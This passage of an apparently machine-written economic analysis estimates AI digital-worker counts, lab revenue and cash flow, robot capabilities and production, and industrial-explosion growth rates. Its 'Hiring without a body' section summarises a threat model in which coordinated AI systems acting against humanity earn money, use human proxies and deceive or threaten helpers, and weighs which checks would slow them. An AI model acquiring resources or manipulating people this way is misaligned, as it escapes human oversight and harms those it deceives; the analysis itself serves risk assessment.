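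### What moves the figure

The number of tokens per task matters most. If a new model needs half as many tokens for the same job, the same chips can do twice as many jobs. The number can also rise, because developers often get better answers by letting a model reason for longer. An AI that succeeds half the time also uses about twice as many tokens per finished task, and someone has to check which attempts failed. caseymilkweed's ratio comes from tasks that models could complete reliably, so it overstates the output of compute on harder tasks.

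The number of workers also depends on the share of chips used for inference. If OpenAI had used all its chips for inference in 2025, Epoch AI's figure of 7 million workers would have risen to about 16 million, but OpenAI would have had no chips left to develop its next model. Dylan Patel says laboratories have typically used about 40% of their compute for inference, 50% for research and 10% for developing the models they release. Unlike most observers, he expects the inference share to fall, because he thinks laboratories will value better models more than extra sales. If OpenAI used 40% of the 1.74 million H100-equivalents it had at the end of 2025 for inference, the workforce would be about 10 million at Epoch AI's rate of 15 workers per chip.

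*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $10 this year would cost 77 cents next year. The cost of some abilities has fallen even faster. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

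Part of the 13-fold fall in cost may come from cheaper chips or smaller profit margins, so the work each chip does may have grown less than 13-fold. Dwarkesh Patel uses a lower figure for software alone, saying that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. With frontier laboratories' computing power growing four- to fivefold a year, he expects their AI workforce to grow about tenfold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would go from 10 million AI workers in 2026 to a billion in 2028.

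This forecast holds worker quality fixed. In practice, customers and laboratories tend to switch to better models, which may need more compute per hour of work. The number of workers of frontier quality should therefore grow more slowly than the number of workers of last year's quality.

### What a count of workers misses

Seven million digital workers would be more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer. But Epoch AI points out that they could not have done the jobs of seven million people, because people do many tasks that AI could not do in 2025 with any amount of compute. A single count also hides how much the number of workers depends on the task. GPT-5 could do the work of many translators, because it could translate a document with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thoughts would fill, but it could not replace even one worker on a task it always failed.

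OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13.07 billion, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a Cape Fear Advisors newsletter series on AI companies' finances. That is about $1,900 a year for each of the 7 million digital workers, far less than a software engineer earns. Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, so revenue understates what the work was worth to them. Even so, OpenAI could have charged much more if it had really had 7 million engineers to hire out.

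Seven million digital workers would be a small addition to the world's workforce, but they would far outnumber the combined staff of the frontier AI laboratories, which Epoch AI puts at around 10,000. If AI could do the laboratories' research, a few million digital workers might speed up AI progress long before there were enough of them to transform the economy. Digital workers could also share what they learn faster than people do. Counting them as if they were human workers can therefore understate their effect, and it leaves out tasks that no person could do.

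### Revenue per megawatt

Anthropic's share prospectus gives the best recent figures for the second link. The company took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, in *Fortune*). *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts its spending on compute and infrastructure that quarter at $9.9 billion.

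The table compares revenue with compute cost over time. The 2025 figures come from press reports that Epoch AI collected. The first-quarter 2026 figures are Anthropic's nine-month totals minus the later quarters.

| Period | Revenue | Compute cost | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.5 billion | $6.8 billion | $0.66 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 |
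| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

Anthropic's fleet had about 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, and Dylan Patel expects it to have more than five by the end of 2026. If it grew steadily between those dates, it averaged between 3.1 and 3.7 gigawatts in the third quarter. Dividing that quarter's annualized revenue and compute cost by this capacity gives revenue of $19–22 million per megawatt and a compute cost of $11–13 million. The cost is within Patel's usual range of $10–15 million.

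His figure for Anthropic's revenue is much higher, at up to $50 million per megawatt, probably because he counts only the capacity used for inference. He describes spending $10 on inference capacity and getting $50 back, which leaves out the chips used for research. If 40% of Anthropic's fleet served customers, $19–22 million per megawatt across the whole fleet would equal roughly $46–55 million per megawatt of the capacity serving customers.

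Anthropic's fleet had about 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt at the end of 2025. At that density, each H100-equivalent generates between $21,000 and $25,000 in revenue a year, or about $2.50 to $2.90 an hour. Actual revenue per H100-equivalent is probably lower, because chips installed since then perform more operations per watt.

The actor with a million chips could therefore earn more than $20 billion a year if it sold AI work as successfully as Anthropic. Without a leading model, it would earn more by renting the chips out. Three-year contracts in August 2025 paid $1.30 to $1.60 per H100-equivalent an hour, or $11–14 billion a year for a million. Buyers who need chips urgently pay far more. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 for chips that Epoch AI estimates at about 280,000 H100-equivalents, or about $4.50 per H100-equivalent an hour. That is more than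 Anthropic earned per chip across all its chips, but probably less than it earned per chip from those serving customers. The owner of a million chips could not count on renting them all at that price, because offering so many would ease the shortage that keeps the price high.

If Anthropic used 40% of its chips to serve customers, each of those chips brought in $6 to $7 an hour. At two to five hours of human-equivalent work per chip-hour, customers paid about $1 to $4 for an hour of that work. This estimate is rough because it applies 2025 work rates to 2026 revenue. Epoch AI found a similar range by another method, estimating that GPT-5 would have cost $1 to $10 to do a debugging job for which a software engineer might charge $50 to $100.

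Companies count revenue differently, so comparisons between them need care. When a customer uses Anthropic's models through Amazon or Google, Anthropic counts the whole payment as revenue and the cloud company's share as a cost. Before 2026, OpenAI counted only the 20% it received from comparable sales by Microsoft. OpenAI estimated early in 2026 that Anthropic's revenue would be about a quarter lower under OpenAI's method.

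### Why revenue need not keep pace with compute

Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Anthropic's compute cost rose by 77% and its revenue by 47%. The additional $4.3 billion of compute came with $5.4 billion of additional revenue, or about $1.26 per additional dollar, compared with an average of $1.72 per dollar of compute. One quarter earlier, each additional dollar of compute had come with more than $3 of additional revenue.

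Expensive compute explains much of the drop. Anthropic bought $5 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter, and Cape Fear Advisors quotes the company as saying that this "costs significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year deals. A laboratory that earns $50 million from a megawatt may be willing to pay $25 million or $40 million for another one, in which case the owners of scarce chips keep much of what the extra work earns.

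Prices for AI work can fall too. An actor that sells twice as much work but has to cut its price by 30% gets only 40% more revenue. Nolan reports that price reductions and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the two quarters. So far, demand has grown fast enough to outweigh the lower prices, but it might not if several laboratories had equally good models and spare chips.

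Chips used for research earn nothing now, although they may lead to a model that earns more later. Dylan Patel infers from Anthropic's slower revenue growth that it had recently been giving more of its new compute to research. If he is right, the marginal return in the third quarter understates what a chip could earn from customers. He also expects revenue per megawatt to stall if laboratories hold back their best models, for safety reasons or because a government requires it, since competitors could then catch up with the models still on sale.

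Customers also keep a large part of the value. Jane Street, a trading firm, is among Anthropic's biggest customers, and Dylan Patel thinks it earns several times what it pays for the AI's work. His figures are guesses, but no firm would keep buying work worth less to it than the price. Society therefore gains more from a unit of compute than the seller earns, and much of the spending power this creates goes to the seller's customers.

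### Revenue and spendable cash

An actor can buy trucks or hire builders only with the money left after it has paid its bills. Anthropic's operating expenses in the third quarter were $17.5 billion, slightly more than its revenue, so it had an operating loss of $567 million. This loss overstates how much cash its operations used, because the expenses included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. The net loss of $23.3 billion is an even poorer guide to cash use, since most of it reflects the rising value of notes that investors can convert into shares.

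Cash flow is a better guide. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports that Anthropic's operations generated $6.6 billion in cash over the first nine months of 2026. Revenue over the same period was $33.2 billion, so operations generated about 20 cents in cash per dollar of revenue. Not all of that cash was free to spend, because operating cash flow doesn't subtract equipment purchases.

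Anthropic has also committed to pay suppliers $895.4 billion, mostly for compute and infrastructure. Of this, $70 billion is due within 12 months, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). A year of revenue at the third quarter's rate would bring in $68 billion, so Anthropic needs to keep growing or draw on its reserves to meet these payments. Its customers, by contrast, can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. About $214 billion of the commitments is conditional or can be terminated, which gives the company some room if demand falls.

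OpenAI was in a weaker position in 2025, when it had $34 billion in costs and $13 billion in revenue. Nearly half of those costs were payments to Microsoft. Investors covered the shortfall, so OpenAI could keep spending.

Most of Anthropic's cash also comes from investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. A laboratory can therefore have a lot of money to spend before its AI has earned much, as long as investors expect large profits later. Investor funding is less secure than revenue in one respect, because investors can change their minds faster than customers can replace a tool they depend on.

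### Who owns what AI earns

Only a legal person, meaning a human being or an organisation such as a company or a state, can own property. An AI system is neither, so it can't own a bank account or be a party to a contract, and the income from its work belongs to whoever the contracts name. When a business buys access to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, through Amazon, Amazon and Anthropic divide the payment according to their agreement. In 2025, Anthropic paid about 8% of its revenue to cloud companies under such agreements. If the business then uses Claude to trade shares, any profit belongs to the business.

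As with chips, an AI agent may direct money it doesn't own, for example if a company lets it choose suppliers and approve payments. The company could withdraw that authority, and a bank or court could freeze the account.

A small group may hold the right to make a company's decisions. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's founders to keep largely running the company through a special class of shares. They would decide how to spend the income from millions of digital workers, within the limits of the company's contracts and the law.

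## What money can buy now: human hands and robots

Until factories can reproduce themselves, turning money into physical work means hiring people or buying robots. People are by far the larger supply. Billions of them do physical work, while manufacturers made only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to an estimate by Denain and Rivière (2026) in the Epoch AI report *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*

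If the owner of a million chips earned $20 billion a year and kept 20 cents of each dollar in cash, as Anthropic recently has, it would have $4 billion a year to spend. That would cover the wages of 100,000 US manual labourers, at Forethought's figure of about $40,000 a year each, but not their tools or materials. It could instead buy about 133,000 humanoid robots at $30,000 each, eight times as many as the world made in 2025, but today's humanoids could do only a small part of the labourers' work.

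### People who follow instructions from AI

AI-directed human labour is physical work done by people who follow instructions from AI systems. A worker might wear a phone with a camera and microphone so an AI could watch the job and give advice. The AI could use the same recordings to improve how a whole factory runs. On a large project, it could follow everyone's progress and change the plan when one crew fell behind. None of this requires better robots, so Forethought expects it to come before automated factories.

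Forethought estimates that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold, by multiplying three gains:

**2 (more productive workers) × 3 (better-run organisations) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12, or roughly 10**

Forethought says it is uncertain about the size of these gains, and all three look closer to upper limits than to central estimates.

The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, so bringing everyone up to their level would at most double output. The gain could be larger if AI pushed people beyond the best of today's workers, which Forethought thinks possible. Forethought also notes that US labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour, but this is weak evidence that output could double, because $26 is twice the lowest wage but only a third more than the midpoint. A bricklayer can learn from advice to do things in a better order, but advice can't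 quickly replace strength or years of practice. On an assembly line, the machinery sets the pace, so a faster worker may just spend more time waiting.

The threefold gain from better organisation is based on the most productive firms, which produce about three times as much as the average. Forethought assumes that AI planning could close this gap. Management probably explains some of it, but top firms may also have newer machines, better locations or products that sell for more, and better instructions to staff wouldn't give a firm new machines. If top firms also employ the best workers, multiplying the first two gains counts those workers twice.

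The last doubling would come from office workers who move into manual jobs once AI can do their old ones. This could happen in a rich country where about half the workforce sits at a desk, but not worldwide. There are about a billion knowledge workers and at least two billion people who do physical work, so even if every knowledge worker switched, the manual workforce would grow by half at most. The newcomers would also need training and equipment, and on a building site with one crane they might add very little.

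If the gains were instead 1.5, 1.5 and 1.25, total output would rise 2.8-fold, so fairly small changes to each number remove three quarters of the estimated effect. A 2.8-fold increase would still be huge for an economy, but it would happen only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work. Forethought thinks the change could in principle be quick, but in practice would depend on regulation and on how readily people adapt.

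A single employer can benefit only from the first two gains, because it has to pay for every extra worker. If AI direction made its workers 1.5 times as productive and its organisation 1.5 times as productive again, 100,000 people would do the work of 225,000. The employer would keep that advantage over its rivals until they adopted the same methods.

### Hiring without a body

Employers can get physical work done without doing it themselves. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* applies this point to AI systems that act against people's wishes. Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that AI can do anything a person could do remotely, and that many AI systems coordinate against humanity. They could earn money, for example through research or trading, and people could hold property and make purchases for them. Some people might help willingly, and others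 because the AI had deceived or threatened them. Karnofsky compares such AIs to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who could act on Earth only through the internet.

The argument is convincing on its main point, that AI systems could gain resources without having bodies. Plenty of human business owners never touch the goods they sell. The argument is much less informative about how quickly the resources would arrive. It also requires a great many capable AIs. Karnofsky imagines several hundred million copies of a human-level system, far more than the 7 million digital workers that OpenAI could deploy in 2025.

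Several things would slow such an AI down. The people who held property for it could keep that property or change their minds about helping. Banks check their customers' identities, and any large employer leaves a trail of tax, payroll and safety records. These checks work less well against a real person who knowingly acts for an AI, because that person's documents are genuine.

Workers can also refuse a job, and are more likely to if it looks dangerous or illegal than if it looks like ordinary construction. Refusal therefore protects better against openly harmful projects than against the gradual build-up of ordinary assets.

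Labour supply limits honest employers as well. A company that needs 5,000 electricians in a town with 1,000 has to recruit the rest from elsewhere, outbid their current employers and house them. Training new electricians takes years. AI instruction might shorten that, but licensing rules would still apply.

### What robots can do in late 2026

Robots would be especially useful to an actor that people wouldn't work for, because they can't resign or report their owner to the police. So far, they can replace people in only a few kinds of job.

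In November 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, an AI model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, describes it as the company's most capable vision-language-action model. The company tested it on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where humanoid robots picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands while another model kept track of the job.

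The robots succeeded 96% of the time, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report. The report adds that Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the speed of the line. If the 96% applies to each bracket, a robot that handled 500 in a shift would get about 20 wrong, and somebody would have to find and correct them. A factory might accept that error rate for brackets but not for safety-critical parts such as brakes.

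Success rates vary a lot between tasks that seem alike to a person. According to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, robot hands using the previous version of the model succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb, but only 36% of attempts to screw one in and 44% of attempts to tie a rubbish bag. The new version works 20–30% faster and improves success rates by 30% to 100%, depending on the task type. Even doubling a 36% success rate would raise it only to 72%.

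General-purpose language models can now control robots too, usually by writing code. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a small humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. The model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could save notes and code as it practiced. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

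OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. GPT-6.2 Astra fitted a part onto a cart beside a conveyor every time. But across all the models, only five dishes reached the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no laundry reached the washing machine. Simulated results may not carry over to real robots, which must work with worn parts and slippery objects.

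Tests on real robots show similar limits but very fast progress. The robotics company XDOF had GPT-6.2 Astra attempt 16 tasks with a two-armed robot, 30 times each. The model's average success rate was 41.2%, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 量子位. GPT-6.2 Astra also spread out a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in 143 attempts.

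Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many such tests in an index. On five benchmarks it has followed since January 2025, the best system now succeeds in at least four out of five attempts on 43% of the tasks. Three months earlier the figure was 25%, and a year before that it was 17%. A list of things robots can't do may therefore be out of date within months.

Results also depend on how the model connects to the robot. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller already trained to move the robot. An AI company may therefore need good robot software as well as a good language model.

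Safety is another reason to keep a person nearby. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when they read about a situation in text, but often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot in it. One small model brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the tests to bring out failures, so this rate is not an estimate of how often it would happen in a real home. But the results suggest that a model's good behaviour in text is poor evidence that it will behave well when controlling a robot.

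### How soon a robot repays its price

In Binder's simple calculation, a fully capable robot that costs $30,000 and replaces labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself after 1,000 hours of work. That would take 42 days if it worked around the clock.

A price of $30,000 is plausible if factories make humanoids in the same numbers as cars. Unitree sells the child-sized G1 for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly hopes to sell its full-size Optimus for $20,000. The other assumptions are further from today's robots, which are often slow, make mistakes and need maintenance. A fuller version of the sum is:

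**hours to repay = price ÷ (hourly wage × relative speed × success rate − hourly running cost)**

Relative speed is the robot's speed as a fraction of a person's. Running costs include electricity, repairs, computing and supervision. The table keeps the price at $30,000 and the wage at $30 an hour, and uses illustrative values for the rest. All the robots work seven days a week.

| Speed and success rate | Hours worked per day | Running cost per hour | Hours of work to repay | Time to repay |
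|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed, 100% | 24 | $0 | 1,000 | 6 weeks |
| Human speed, 100% | 16 | $0 | 1,000 | 9 weeks |
| Half speed, 90% | 16 | $0 | 2,222 | 20 weeks |
| Half speed, 90% | 16 | $3 | 2,857 | 26 weeks |
| Quarter speed, 80% | 8 | $3 | 10,000 | 3.4 years |

The half-speed robot would still be an excellent investment. The slowest one earns only $3 an hour after costs, and it might wear out or become obsolete before it had paid for itself. The formula also overstates the value of unreliable robots, because it counts a failed attempt as zero rather than as a loss. A robot that drops a part into a machine and stops the production line may cost its owner more in an hour than it earns in a week.

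Forethought's own calculation uses a robot price of $100,000. It multiplies a labourer's $40,000 a year by three because the robot works day and night, and by two because AI directs it to work as well as the most productive people. The robot then earns $240,000 a year and repays its price in five months. Binder's robot would earn about $263,000 a year, so the two calculations differ mainly in the price of the robot.

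For robots that rely on a frontier language model, the cost of computing can outweigh all other costs. Playground found that the best language model finished one in ten of the hardest tasks in a leading test with real robots. Each completed task took about 30 minutes and used $115 worth of tokens. If a person paid $30 an hour could do the same task in ten minutes, the labour would cost $5, so the robot would lose $110 with each success and never repay its purchase price. Just to cover the cost of tokens, it would need to do a task that takes a person almost four hours.

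This could change quickly. If progress continued for a year at its pace since September, Playground projects that the model would finish nine in ten of these tasks, at about three minutes and $12 each. That would still be more than $5, but the projection counts only the savings from failing less often, and cheaper tokens could make up the difference. For simple, repetitive jobs, a smaller model trained for one kind of robot may already cost much less to run, because the most capable systems are the most expensive.

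### How many robots factories can make

However good robots are, buyers are limited by how many are made. The table shows how many of each type manufacturers made in 2025 and how fast production has been growing. The last two columns assume that demand jumps at the end of 2027 because robots have become able to do most manual work. They give the yearly rate of production that Denain and Rivière think the world could reach three years later.

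| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time | Clearly achievable by end of 2030 | Plausible but harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | no estimate | no estimate |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years | no estimate | no estimate |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

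The numbers are a poor measure of how much work the machines can do. Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners, and a drone can inspect a roof but can't repair it. Four-legged robots mainly do inspection and security work.

Humanoid production is growing fastest, but the trend is unreliable because it starts from a very low base and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. If production kept doubling every six months, it would reach about 75 million a year by 2031. Quadruped robots give a better idea of how a useful product might grow. Chinese manufacturers now sell basic models for about $1,600, over 90% less than the American company Boston Dynamics charges.

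Denain and Rivière looked at wars to estimate the effect of a jump in demand. American fighter plane production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War effort and 2.8-fold a year during it, so growth sped up by a factor of 2.2. In the cases they consider most comparable, the factor was between 1.4 and 2.2. Quadruped production already grows about 2.3-fold a year. Multiplying that by 1.4 to 2.2 gives growth of 3.2- to 5.1-fold a year, so production would double every five to seven months.

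Other cases fall outside that range. American production of synthetic rubber went from almost no growth to growing 4.65-fold a year, while the war in Ukraine sped up world production of small piloted drones by a factor of only about 1.2. Robots that could do most manual work might attract much more money than any of these products did, but a wartime government can order car factories to make tanks, and ordinary customers can't.

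Production can't rise much faster than the trend until new factories open. Building one takes six to nine months in China, regardless of cost, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an American car plant can take as little as six months. To make 10 million humanoids a year, the world would need about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building those plants would take roughly 40,000 people, and running them would take another 40,000 to 120,000.

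Most humanoid robot components are plentiful. A million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of the cameras made each year. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A typical humanoid needs six planetary reducers for joints such as the thighs, and the world makes about three million a year. That is enough for 500,000 humanoids a year, if no other industry buys any. Production of another type of reducer, common in elbows, sets the same limit.

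A robot with very dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers, but better software might let simple grippers do work that now seems to need fingers. Reducer factories don't need the clean rooms that chip factories do, and Chinese firms are expanding quickly. Denain and Rivière think supply could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand jumped, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

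Their forecasts assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion, without superhuman AI or robots that build robots, either of which could speed it up. But even if factories made 10 million perfect humanoids a year and each worked around the clock, one year's robots would do the work of only about 42 million people on a 40-hour week. That is at most about 2% of the people who do physical work today.

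Existing machines may offer a quicker route. Binder points out that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over half a century, but that they couldn't see or think, so engineers had to program every motion at great expense. Factories already have millions of these arms. An AI that could program them cheaply would make them useful for more jobs without anyone building new robots. The arms would still be bolted to the floor, so this would help manufacturing much more than construction or repairs.

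### When one buyer wants a great many

A buyer with $4 billion could pay for 133,000 humanoids but couldn't expect delivery next month. Suppose the buyer waits until the end of 2027, when Denain and Rivière expect current trends to bring production to about 200,000 a year, and then orders 400,000. If production doubles every year after that and manufacturers reserve half their output for this buyer, it gets 100,000 robots in the first year and 200,000 in the second. The last robots arrive after about two years and three months. For a buyer who pays in advance, that wait matters far more than whether each robot earns back its price in six weeks or twenty.

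The price is unlikely to stay at $30,000 either. A robot that earned $263,000 a year would pay for itself within a year even at a price of $260,000. Buyers who knew this would bid against each other, and manufacturers and suppliers of scarce parts would keep much of the gain, as the owners of scarce chips do now. The six-week payback is therefore a reasonable estimate for someone who buys a few capable robots before others notice how useful they are, but not for someone who wants a million.

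Binder expects investors to also outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers, which would raise the prices of physical goods at first. Higher prices would bring idle factories back into use and might draw more people into factory work. A buyer could also fund new plants in return for the first robots they produce. This would add to the world's supply of robots, but only after the plants were ready and their suppliers had expanded too.

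A company that outbids other customers gets robots sooner but doesn't add to the world's total. If it pays double for 50,000 humanoids that would have gone to hospitals and warehouses, its physical capacity grows and theirs grows more slowly. A forecast of world output would show no change, even though the company would have a larger share of the world's robots.

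## How fast an automated industry could reproduce itself

Once robots and factories can build more robots and factories without human workers, an owner can buy some machines and wait for them to multiply instead of buying every machine it wants. With today's production methods, such an industry could probably double every one to two years, although the first doubling would take about four years because the economy now makes too few machines and too many consumer goods. If technology improved, each doubling could take less time than the one before. This accelerating growth is called an industrial explosion.

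When an industry grows exponentially, its doubling time matters more than the purchase price of its robots. Suppose one owner starts with 1,000 robots, along with the mines and factories needed to copy them, and everything doubles each year. After ten years, that owner has about a million robots. Another owner pays half as much per robot and so starts with 2,000, but its industry takes two years to double, so after ten years it has only 64,000. Halving the price is worth one doubling, which the first owner gets by waiting one more year.

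### The von Neumann growth rate

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. The simplest case is an economy with a single product that serves as both material and equipment. For example, such an economy might make 100 units a year using 200 units of equipment. Production uses up 50 of the 100 units as material, and another 10 replace the 5% of equipment that wears out each year. The remaining 40 add 20% to the stock of equipment, so the economy grows by 20% a year. If growth compounds continuously, the doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.69) divided by the growth rate, which is about 3.5 years at 20% a year.

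A real economy has many products, so tables of numbers (matrices) replace the single numbers. Let x be the list of each industry's yearly output. The matrix A contains the inputs that each industry uses up per unit of output, and K contains the equipment and buildings it needs per unit of yearly output. A fraction δ of this capital wears out each year. If every industry grows at the same rate g, total output has to cover the inputs, the replacements and the new capital:

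**x = Ax + (g + δ)Kx**

Moving Ax to the left and multiplying both sides by the inverse of (I − A), where I is the identity matrix, gives:

**(I − A)⁻¹Kx = x/(g + δ)**

The matrix (I − A)⁻¹K contains the total output needed to build the capital behind each product, including what suppliers need from their own suppliers. Multiplying x by this matrix changes its size but leaves the proportions between industries the same. In mathematical terms, x is an eigenvector of the matrix and 1/(g + δ) is the matching eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue, λ, is the one that comes with a workable mix of industries, in which no output is negative. Therefore:

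**g = 1/λ − δ**

In the one-product economy, λ is 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4, so g is 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20, as before.

When an economy has more than one industry, the slowest to copy can limit how fast the others grow. Suppose a machine factory needs half a machine of equipment and half a unit of electricity for each machine it makes per year, and power stations need two machines for each unit of electricity. Each machine made per year then requires half a machine in the factory and one in the power stations, or 1.5 in total. If nothing wears out, the economy can grow by 1/1.5, or 67%, a year. Halving the equipment the factory needs would raise this to 80%, while halving the equipment the power stations need would raise it to 100%.

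### What US production data imply

Damon Binder applied this method to the United States in a four-part series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). Government input-output tables record what each industry buys from the others. Binder divided the 2017 tables into 398 sectors and added data on how much capital each sector has, how fast it wears out and how fully plants use it. He assumed that machines could do all human work but that production methods otherwise stayed the same. He left out foreign trade, so the economy had to make everything it used.

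Replacing workers still costs money. Binder assumed the same $30,000 robot as in his payback calculation, and 10¹⁵ operations a second to match a human brain, though plausible estimates of that figure span four orders of magnitude. An eight-chip server, which costs about $425,000 with its share of the data centre, would then replace about 130 workers, or 16 per chip. This is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 15 digital workers per inference chip, but the agreement doesn't make either number much more reliable because both have wide ranges.

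The growth rate also depends on how many hours factories run. The table shows Binder's revised results from May 2026, which are moderately lower because they use more realistic robot and computing costs. "Full production" means that plants run at capacity during their existing shifts. "Emergency" means that they run day and night, as in a war, with pauses for maintenance. In the last column, plants never stop. Each row adds a cost or delay to the row above.

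| What the calculation includes | Current use | Full production | Emergency | Never stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Doubled capital needs for mining and fuel | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Some output consumed | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

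These are growth rates per year, so 0.69 means output doubles in a year. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns. With delays included and everything reinvested, it would double every 9 to 14 months. The last row uses a standard economic model of how people divide income between spending and saving, and gives doubling times of about 1.2 to 2.2 years. Binder doesn't much trust any model of saving in such an unusual economy. A military race could push saving far above the model's figure, and attractive new consumer goods could push it below.

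If robot bodies cost ten times as much and each worker's replacement needed ten times as much computing, the emergency rate would fall by less than half, from 0.79 to 0.46, for a doubling time of 1.5 years. Even in the fastest-growing economy, robots make up only 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%. Construction accounts for 19.5%, up from 4.7% of the US economy today, and machinery for 17.1%, up from 1.1%. The owner of a million chips would therefore have a large stake in one of the smallest industries and would still depend on the others.

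The calculation gives a maximum growth rate, not a forecast. A forum member who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. The comment is fair, because Binder's results assume full automation and can't show when, or whether, it will happen. They are still good evidence that factories are not inherently too slow to copy.

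### Changing what the economy makes

An automated industry could start small and still grow large within a couple of decades. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder first considers investors who build an industry that runs without people and reinvests all its output. The existing economy stays the same size and supplies a fixed fraction f of its output each year as new capital. If k is the value of capital needed per unit of yearly output, the new industry catches up with the old economy after:

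**time = ln(1 + gk/f) / g**

Because f appears inside a logarithm, investing much less causes only a moderate delay. Investing 13% of GDP, roughly what the United States now invests in physical capital, gets the new industry there in about five years. Investing 0.1%, or 130 times less, takes about twelve. By the same reasoning, the owner of a million chips, with $4 billion a year to invest, could match the present US economy in about 15 years.

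The formula greatly overstates that owner's prospects, because it assumes that even a tiny industry can make everything it needs. A complete industry includes steel mills and chip factories, and one advanced chip factory can cost more than $10 billion. A small owner would have to buy most of its parts for years from suppliers who could raise their prices or refuse to sell.

Binder's fuller model follows 71 sectors of the US economy as a planner redirects investment towards the fastest-growing mix while keeping consumption at or above today's level. Machinery and metal production double within months, because the United States makes little of either compared with what rapid growth requires. Of the sectors that matter most for growth, electricity and other utilities take the longest to double, because they are already a large part of the economy and need a lot of capital to expand. Binder uses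 their output to measure the size of the whole economy because every industry needs energy.

| How plants run | Average construction delay | Limit on saving | Years until utility output doubles | Years until it quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current use | None | None beyond protecting current consumption | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Emergency | None | None beyond protecting current consumption | 2.4 | 3.8 |
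| Emergency | Half a year | 50% of output | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| Emergency | One year | 30% of output | 6.7 | More than 10 |

With plausible delays, energy production doubles in roughly four years, and the second doubling takes about half as long. Tearing down existing buildings and machines for reuse would cut a few months at most, because people still use most of that capital and much of it is housing, which is of little use for building factories. Saving more than about 70% of output doesn't help, because machinery makers can't expand fast enough to use the extra money.

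In the emergency scenario, the number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. The 20 million figure roughly matches the harder of Denain and Rivière's production forecasts, which assume that people still run the factories.

In the model, the planner knows what to build from the first day, and the automated economy is already mature. Real investors would probably hesitate, and builders would have to learn to use the robots, which would slow the first doubling. On the other hand, the economy may already have shifted towards machinery by the time AI can do all human work. A single country could also import machine tools to speed up its transition, but the world as a whole couldn't.

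### Production methods for cheap labour

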